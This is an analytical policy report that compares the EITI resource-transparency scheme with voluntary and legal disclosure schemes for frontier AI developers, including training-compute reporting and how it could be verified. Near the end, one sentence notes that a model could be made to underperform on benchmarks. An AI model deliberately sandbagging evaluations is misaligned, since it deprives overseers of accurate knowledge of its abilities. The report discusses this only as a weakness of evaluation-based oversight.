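Much of the difficulty comes from self-selection, because governments choose whether to join. Suppose a president elected on a promise to clean up the oil ministry dismisses corrupt officials, reforms the customs service and joins EITI in the same year. If corruption then falls, a study may credit EITI with the whole improvement, even if joining mattered least. Another president might join mainly to please aid donors and use membership as a substitute for reform. If many governments do the same, a study could conclude that EITI has no effect even though it helps governments that take it seriously.

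Fenton Villar's weighting cannot fully solve this problem, because it matches countries on what they were like in 2002 and would miss a reformer who took office in 2009. He calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than double the likelihood of membership to overturn his main result, which he regards as reasonably reassuring. But the election of a reforming government could plausibly do that. Another team, which tried to model the decision to join, found a small increase in corruption after countries became members.

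Corruption is also hard to measure. Researchers can't observe bribes directly across dozens of countries, so they rely on what experts and the public believe. Those perceptions may improve as soon as a government announces that it is joining the EITI, before it has published anything. Zambian officials said they wanted to join partly to correct misconceptions about corruption. Perceptions may also worsen while corruption is falling, if an EITI report exposes an old theft. The indices also cover the whole public sector, so honest accounting for copper royalties may barely change a country's score if traffic police still take bribes.

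The choice of corruption index alone can also change the result of an EITI study. Such a study depends on measuring how corruption changes within a country over time, and for those changes the correlations between the Bayesian indicator and comparable measures are below 0.5. The correlations are above 0.9 for differences in corruption between countries.

If EITI worked mainly by accumulating evidence against corrupt officials, its effect should grow over the years. Fenton Villar found no sign that longer membership brought larger improvements, and he suggests that the change may be fairly abrupt. An abrupt change would fit a burst of good publicity at least as well as a lasting fall in corruption. But he notes that some governments were slow to implement EITI for years after joining, so time since joining is a poor measure of implementation. Papyrakis and colleagues did find larger benefits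 with longer participation, but the index they used is less comparable from year to year. Together, the studies offer no good evidence of a large effect on national corruption, and the data are too crude to distinguish a small effect from none.

### More investment, but little evidence on poverty

U4's review found relatively strong evidence that countries receive more foreign investment and more aid after they join EITI. It found no studies of whether governments then keep a larger share of the revenue, and little evidence of better living standards. More investment in a mine could leave citizens worse off if the contract is bad or the money disappears.

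EITI's 2025 report cites a growing body of research that associates better governance and transparency with investment, tax collection and public finances. That research concerns governance in general as well as EITI, and an association does not rule out self-selection. Voconiq and Square Circle found few cases in which private lenders or investors had cited a country's or company's commitment to EITI as a factor in their decisions, except where donor money was also involved. They did find that some aid and lending programmes use EITI as a condition or an indicator. EITI may attract money mainly because public lenders ask for a commitment to it, in which case the benefit depends on a decision those lenders could reverse.

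### Leaving when the demands grow

The United States implemented EITI from March 2014 to November 2017. Several American companies refused to report under the procedures that the national group had agreed, including five official supporters of EITI: Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Hess and Noble Energy (EITI, 2018). The Trump administration then withdrew the country, claiming that enforcing the standard was inconsistent with American law, according to BusinessLIVE's *NGOs want Exxon and Chevron kicked off anti-corruption extractive industries body* (2018).

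The campaigners in that headline had written to EITI's chair and accused the two companies of a "repeated and willful violation" of its code of conduct. Neither company lost its Board seat as a result. Chevron remained until June 2022, and ExxonMobil was still there after EITI's 2023 conference. There is also no sign that leaving EITI harmed the American government much. A rich country doesn't much need the aid or the signal to investors that membership can bring.

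When the United States repealed a rule on revenue disclosure in February 2017, Chevron (2017) said that its leadership in EITI best represented its long-standing commitment to transparency. But supporting EITI demanded little of a company at the time. In 2022, EITI defined what it expected of supporting companies, including disclosure of their owners, their contracts and their payments to governments for each project. Its secretariat then assessed their compliance. Two civil society members of EITI's Board, writing for Publish What You Pay, reported that 73 percent of supporting companies did not meet the expectation on ownership. The assessment also found that 30 percent neither disclosed their taxes and payments in countries outside the scheme nor explained why. The two Board members said that Chevron and ExxonMobil had done neither in the United States.

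On 28 September 2023, Chevron wrote to EITI's chair, Helen Clark, to withdraw as a supporting company. According to EITI's statement on the letter, Chevron said it wanted to focus on environmental, social and governance reporting and on the financial disclosures required by the countries where it operates. It planned to keep taking part in national EITI schemes where it extracts oil and gas. ConocoPhillips had already left. The two Board members thought Chevron probably wanted to avoid scrutiny. The timing fits their view but doesn't prove it, and they were long-standing critics of the company. ExxonMobil also fell short of the expectations but stayed and kept its Board seat, so falling short did not force a company to leave.

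Leaving EITI did Chevron little obvious harm. EITI's executive director expressed regret, and campaigners criticised the company. In 2024, a *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, a filing in which investors try to influence how other shareholders vote, listed the withdrawal as evidence that Chevron was retreating from transparency. This bad publicity didn't stop Chevron from drilling or selling oil. Larkfield could probably leave an AI standard with as little harm, unless its customers insisted on membership.

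Soon after Chevron left the initiative, an American law required it to publish its 2023 payments to governments. Bloomberg's *Chevron Paid More to African Petrostates Than the US in 2023* (2024) reports that the company revealed these figures for the first time in its September 2024 filing. They included $6.25 billion in taxes and shared oil production for Nigeria, Angola and Equatorial Guinea, and $1.99 billion in taxes and royalties for the United States.

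## What developers are asked to publish about their models, and how much they do

Unlike mining companies in EITI countries, which know which payments they have to report, frontier developers have no set list of what to disclose. Since 2023 they have made promises to the American government, at an international summit in Seoul, and under a G7 code of conduct. They also publish documents of their own design. None of these arrangements includes a body that checks whether the published information is true.

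| Scheme | What it covers | Who receives the information | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | The public for some of it; governments and other companies for some of the rest | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework for severe risks | The public, with more detail for governments | Nobody |
| System cards | One model's capabilities, tests and safeguards | The public | Nobody, unless the developer invites outside testers |
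| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | A company's risk management as a whole | The public | Officials check that the form is complete, not that it is true |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can do and how safe they are, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as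 climate change and cancer.

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required the companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no way to monitor the other seven. The first version also covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so on a literal reading, a company that never overtook the leaders had promised nothing about its models. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

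Wang and colleagues turned the 16 companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own public documents for evidence up to 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53 percent, with a range from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, had the six highest scores.

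The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half the points.

The 17 percent is a good measure of how much an outsider can find out about weight security, but not of the security itself. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, so the 11 companies with that score do not necessarily leave theirs unguarded. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, and Wang and colleagues concede that the promise to protect weights hardly suits them.

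A high score is also hard to interpret, because it can show that a company did what it promised but not that it did so because of the promise. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House pledge, and would probably have kept publishing system cards without the pledge. Wang and colleagues' automated search covered the period from the start of 2023, so it could include actions taken before the pledge. They scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once, so there is no earlier score or group of non-signatories to compare them with.

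Early signatories scored higher than late ones. The pledge could explain this, but the early signatories were mostly the largest developers, which publish the most anyway, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about each part of it. This would help to show what had changed, provided that the companies were honest about what they had already been doing.

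### Safety frameworks and system cards

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could withhold sensitive details from the public but were to share more with governments they trusted.

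It is much easier to check whether a company has published a named document by a deadline than whether it has empowered its safety teams, which was one of the White House indicators. But the companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves when a model has reached one. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company rates each model's capability in several categories of risk. A model rated "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. A company could technically keep the Seoul promise with a framework so loose that no model would ever breach it.

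The system card is the place to look for how a particular model measured up to its developer's framework. Developers decide when to publish these cards, and some have come out late. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on the cards' quality. It examined what 13 companies disclosed about their main models. The companies generally reported a wide range of tests but often said little about their methods, and outsiders could not repeat the tests from the details given. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before its release.

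None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This is a serious omission, because a model can do well on questions it was trained on without being able to handle new ones. Suppose Larkfield reports that its model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests. If those requests were in the training data, the figure is very weak evidence of how the model will respond to the same requests worded differently.

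Companies that choose which risks to discuss also tend to choose familiar ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes unlisted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both write a great deal about misalignment. Still, a common list of required topics could lead companies to address risks they now leave out.

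### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 came closest to producing such a list. In 2023 it adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after the Hiroshima summit where the work began. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then wrote a form on which companies could report how they follow the code, and opened the reporting scheme in February 2025.

The form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks; managing risks and securing information; publishing reports on AI systems; governing the company and handling incidents; labelling AI-generated content; funding safety research; and benefiting society. Companies could answer a few questions with yes or no, and most in their own words at any length. One question covered the same topics as the White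 House commitment on weights, namely how the company limits access to unreleased weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

Companies must attest that their answers are true, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving false information or acting contrary to its report, but someone else would have to discover the problem first. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes about three to four hours to complete, which is hardly enough time for a company to change the practices it describes.

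A company can satisfy these checks while writing very little. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 30 of the 39 answers, including the one on weights and insider threats, do little more than direct the reader to Anthropic's own website or documents. Anthropic may well explain these things properly on its website, but it can rewrite those pages at any time, and the report would then no longer record what the company had disclosed in April 2025.

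Anthropic was not the only company to do this. About a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Brookings Institution that also drew on a survey of 110 people who work on AI and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models, so a customer comparing two developers might find that their reports covered different things.

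Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which had the form "Does your organization do X?" and so invited a company to confirm that a policy existed. They also noticed that some of the developers with the most public scrutiny and the most staff to write a good report gave less detail than smaller companies.

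The assessment is more positive about the effects inside companies. Filling in the form can help staff work out who is responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. This benefit is plausible, especially for a small company with no risk team, but the evidence comes mostly from people involved in the scheme.

Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to ask companies for numbers and to have them state which parts of a report have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings. They also suggest that governments consider good reports when buying or funding AI, which would give the reports a consequence they now lack. Companies may resist some of this. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed reporting companies and consulted others about the scheme, their proposal to score or rank the reports drew objections.

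By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 since the start of October 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, some of which reported in both years. The total doesn't show how much of the frontier the scheme covers, because the reporters include a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported twice. The OECD (2025) names Google among the first year's reporters, and Google is probably also the unnamed American company in the 2026 list. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported. Amazon reported in October 2025 but not since, so by 19 November it had exceeded the twelve months the rules allow between reports.

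In May 2026 the OECD launched a new version of the form. OECD (2026) listed 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon and Mistral but not Meta or xAI. Only about 20 of the 55 had done so by 19 November. Some of the others may just be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but completing a form is a small commitment.

Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* reports that the new version of the OECD questionnaire has more closed questions, and that model developers now answer slightly different questions from companies that only use AI. These changes should make the reports easier to compare, but not more credible, because the OECD still does not verify what companies submit.

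### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The schemes so far depend on companies agreeing to take part. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, ranks developers whether they agree or not. It covers companies that make foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many uses, and has come out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

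The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. About a third concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and the rest how people use it. For each indicator, the team writes a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. A company gets the point only if it has published that information about its main model.

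The first indicator in the 2025 edition is "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic got the point because the system card for Claude 4 answers this question. The card lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

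The passage does not include the third parties' names or the amount of data from each source. Separate indicators cover the five largest sources of each kind, so a company can earn the first point without earning those. The first point also does not mean that anyone outside Anthropic has confirmed that the users opted in.

The example also shows how much the schemes depend on the same documents. Anthropic's Hiroshima report refers readers to its system cards, the index team took its evidence from a system card, and Wang and colleagues searched model cards and safety frameworks for evidence. If a developer does well in all three, that may only mean that three groups read the same account, written by the developer about its own work.

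In 2023 the team gathered public information itself, then let each company dispute its scores. In 2024 it asked companies to write their own reports, which could include previously unpublished information. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports, and the team wrote the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

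| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, but none of them makes models near the highest level of capability. Most developers that do were in a middle group of seven, which averaged 36. This group included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the team scored. The overall average of 41 therefore probably slightly overstates how transparent frontier developers are.

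Wan and colleagues suggest that the five end up in the middle because a very low rank would embarrass them, while nothing rewards them for a very high one. The three leaders fit this explanation, since they all sell mainly to other businesses, which are more likely than consumers to want documents about a model before paying for it. But three companies are too few to prove this, and Amazon, which the team also classes as focused on businesses, is in the middle group.

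### Whether transparency really fell in 2025

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results, with the average score down 17 points in a year and a half. But the team had changed which companies it scored, which indicators it used and how it gathered information, and each of these changes could lower the average without any company becoming more secretive.

The team scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time in 2025. Midjourney and xAI got 14 each, and the other two got about 30. The remaining nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the fall in the average score.

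The changes to the indicators are harder to allow for. There are still 100, but the team rewrote many of them, added new ones and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several stricter. In earlier editions, for instance, a company could earn separate points for describing its model's risks and for demonstrating them, but in 2025 it had to publish the full list of risks it had considered. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points. Scoring the 2025 documents against the old indicators would show how many points it lost because of the changes.

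Wan and colleagues report that all the companies faced the same new indicators, and that Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The first three falls are too small to mean much. The new indicators alone don't explain the falls for Meta and Mistral, because Amazon lost so little under them.

The way the team gathered information could explain part of Mistral's fall. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the team had to rely on what it could find. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, partly because they can disclose new facts. But Anthropic didn't write its own report in 2025 either, and it lost only 5 points. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so this change can't explain their falls.

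The clearest evidence of a decline, which doesn't depend on scores, is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues mention other cases. So some companies became less open, Meta most clearly, but the 17-point drop exaggerates how much the industry changed. The same caution applies to the small rise since 2023, when the average was 37.

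No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 paper. The latest scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. The index found companies especially secretive about what happens after a model's release, and some newer work covers this subject. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by Partnership on AI of how well 13 companies document the use of their models, incidents, user feedback and effects on society.

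### Better conduct or better paperwork

When the index began, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the founders hoped comparison with competitors would motivate companies to become more open. The second edition, in 2024, gave some evidence that it did. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and every company also scored in 2023 published something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

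This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a score on the White House commitments. The team asked for specific facts, and the companies published them in reports written for the index. They might have published some of these facts anyway, but probably not all at once and in the same format. Some companies also set up internal procedures for deciding what to disclose, which could be useful long after the index's questions change.

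However, most of this was a change in what companies published rather than in what they did. The new information was mainly about labour, computing power and rules for users. Several companies gained points on labour by explaining that they did not use human workers to create training data, which informed readers but did not benefit any workers. Under the 2025 indicators, a company can earn a point for publishing what it pays its data workers even if the pay is very low. This is reasonable in an index of transparency, but it means a rising score is not evidence of better treatment of workers or safer models.

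The gains may not last either. AI21 Labs raised its score a great deal with new disclosures in 2024 but had withdrawn some of them by the next edition. It lost a few points for this, and the index had no means of requiring it to restore the information. Wan and colleagues also found that scores depend a lot on companies' effort, so a company can improve its rank by assigning more staff to the report.

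A few indicators do require a company to act. A company gets the point for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, only if it runs one, and it can disclose the overlap between its training data and its tests only if it has measured it. Indicators like these are the most likely to change what companies do, because a company has to do the work before it can report it. No company had published an adequate answer about the overlap by the 2025 edition.

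## Reporting the computing power used in training

Training compute is one of the few facts about a model that outsiders could check against a second record. There are two ways to calculate it, each based on different information, some of which cloud companies and chip sellers also hold. Governments also use compute in their rules, mainly to decide which models deserve attention.

### Why rules use compute

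Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Training compute is a single number, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts companies with small budgets. The study puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the EU's threshold, at about $7 million, which is little for a frontier developer but a lot for a university department. Compute is also hard to hide entirely, because the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for two to four months, and somebody has to sell the chips, house them and supply the electricity.

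The main reason for reporting training compute is that it has tracked capability. In a comparison of 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of text, which is what most of their training teaches them to do. Developers acted on this pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. But the pattern holds for average performance over many tasks. According to Erben and colleagues, compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task, so nobody can tell from a compute figure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

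### Two ways to calculate it

The first method uses facts about the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The second method uses facts about the hardware:

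compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

The example below uses the size of Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta published, and a cluster close to the one Meta used. The utilisation is an assumption, and the training time was chosen to make the two methods agree.

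| Worked example | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| From the hardware | 16,000 chips × 989 trillion operations a second × 40% × 69 days | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The simple formula leaves out some of the work that long texts require. A more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation. Hardware-based estimates depend on the number format, because chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An outsider who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of about two. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when someone has to guess some of the inputs.

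### When the two figures disagree

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, multiplies its parameters by its tokens and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Its cloud provider's bills show that it rented the 16,000 chips in the example for 40 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would have performed about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the reported figure. Larkfield's figure would be right only if utilisation were about 16 percent, which is unusually low.

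There could be an innocent explanation, such as weeks of experiments that do not count as training, or chips standing idle after a fault. Larkfield may also have left out a later stage of training. As in EITI's reconciliation of payments, the gap does not show which explanation is true, but a validator would know to ask for the chip logs and the token count for each stage.

It is less clear how large a gap should cause concern. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a more than tenfold difference as implausible. This is very lenient, because the American threshold described below is only ten times the European one. In its guidance on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the European Commission (2025) expects a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent. Even within that margin, a developer could honestly misjudge which side of the European threshold it is on, since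 30 percent more than Larkfield's figure would be 1.17 × 10^25.

The comparison also proves little if Larkfield supplies both figures, because it could choose a utilisation rate that makes them match. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own numbers would not detect fraud.

### Who could supply the second figure

Cloud providers are the most promising source of evidence for checking a developer's reported computing power. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Use of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is good evidence of a large training run. The records normally give only an upper limit on the computing power used in training at that provider, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. A developer could also split its training among several providers. The check is weakest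 where the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google.

European regulators would struggle to obtain these records because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe and cloud companies may refuse to reveal a client's business. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that developers could voluntarily ask their own providers for the records as proof. This would suit a voluntary standard well, because the client whose confidentiality is at stake would be making the request.

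Chip sellers could report large sales, which would show who owns enough hardware to train a frontier model. But owning chips is weak evidence of how much computing power went into training a particular model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that, according to media reports, most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. An estimate for any one model based on all of OpenAI's chips would have been far too high.

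An investigator could also use electricity records to estimate how long the chips ran, and from that how much compute the training used. A meter reading from the electricity supplier would be much better evidence than the developer's own energy estimate, though it may include other jobs running in the same data centre.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, and other outside estimators can estimate training compute without access to the developer, using published model details, reports about hardware or a model's test results. But if they take the parameter and token counts from the developer, their estimate is not really independent. Estimating from test results avoids this problem, but better data or methods can make a model score higher than its compute would suggest, so a surprising score is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a false report.

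### Thresholds and who checks them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required reports on computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. The cluster reports could have helped officials find developers that had not reported their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

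The EU's threshold is still in force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and may pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue in its notice that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The cluster in the example would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days of training and 10^26 after six months.

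The words "learning that the model will reach it" could require developers to give notice before training starts. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be reasonably certain of this once it has committed the chips and settled the training plan, typically between a few days and two weeks before the main run. A notice at that point would come months earlier than a system card published on launch day, but it would contain little information about risk because nobody could have tested the model yet.

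The total also depends on what counts as training. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If another model writes 100 practice examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the developer counts the compute used to write all 100, unless the examples are public. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count.

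These rules can produce very different totals. If a developer builds one model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule adds up their training compute and gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25. Both methods are defensible, but a standard has to choose one so that its members' figures are comparable. The Commission's guidance is not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

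Developers must give their records of compute and energy use to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, when it asks, but the Act does not require them to publish the figures. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that changes to the law in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, testing models and imposing fines. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An employee who had seen the training logs could use the channel to report a false figure that would not show up in bills or meter readings.

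Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to requests for information. The requests concerned safety and security measures, so they are not evidence that the Commission has checked how much computing power any company used in training.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which has yet to take effect, also use 10^26 FLOP to define the models they cover. California does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used in training.

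| Scheme | Threshold | Voluntary? | Who can check the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | No | Nobody now |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No | The AI Office, using documents it demands |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 FLOP | No | Developers first judge for themselves whether they are covered |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | None | Yes | The index team checks that a figure is public, not that it is true |

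Nobody is responsible for checking the computing figures that developers publish, although a regulator can check unpublished ones. A voluntary standard could fill this gap if its validator could compare published figures with cloud records.

### What developers publish voluntarily

The 2025 transparency index has nine indicators on compute. They cover the compute for the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of training, the chips, the company that provided them, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the developer divides its compute among teams. A developer that answered them all would give outsiders most of what they need for the hardware calculation and tell them who else has the records. But Wan and colleagues found that training compute is one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

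In 2024, several companies disclosed their FLOP figures and hardware for the first time in reports for the index. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour, and someone who knew which chips the company had used could have judged whether this was realistic. In 2025 the company published neither figure for its newer model. The public lost little information about the frontier, because the 2024 compute figure was only 6 percent of the EU threshold. Still, figures that a company can stop publishing at any time are of limited use for tracking trends.

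Outsiders can calculate the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the model's size, the amount of training text and details of the computing cluster. Developers of closed models, whose weights are kept private, often publish none of these. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 also seem to be lacking. Compute figures are therefore hardest to find for the models that the thresholds are mainly meant to cover.

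### Whether compute still indicates risk

Even an accurate figure is useful only if readers can infer something about the model from it. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, with smaller models often beating larger ones. She also argued that neither the American nor the European threshold had a clear scientific justification.

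OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the problem. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, to continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, even though it does better on many useful tasks such as coding. This is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI says the exact numbers are uncertain.

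Epoch AI explains that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, than for post-training, which refines it. Around September 2024, developers found much better ways to use post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training can match a model that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

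OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once these limits eased. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public compute figure to test this prediction.

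Some post-training uses so little compute that it barely affects the total. Erben and colleagues calculate that one such step, for a model derived from Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the original training compute. The step improved overall scores only slightly, but they warn that similar techniques can greatly strengthen particular capabilities, including some relevant to serious risks.

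Developers can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Larkfield might train a large model with 10^26 FLOP and distil it into a small one with 5 × 10^24. The Commission's guidance does not count the large model's training towards the small model's total, so the small model would fall below the EU threshold even if it had much of the larger one's ability.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A finished model can reason longer about a question, or produce many answers and select the best one. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute from thresholds for developers because users usually decide the amount. That assigns responsibility sensibly, but it means that two models with the same training figure could pose very different risks in use.

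Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They reply that a threshold does not have to measure danger, because it can pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and evaluators can then test what those models can do. GPT-5 does not refute this, because a model can use less compute than its predecessor and still be far above the threshold. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, are an obvious alternative, but they need a finished model, and a developer could make its model underperform on them. The cost of training is another, but there is no agreed way to calculate it, since it may or may not include salaries and experiments.

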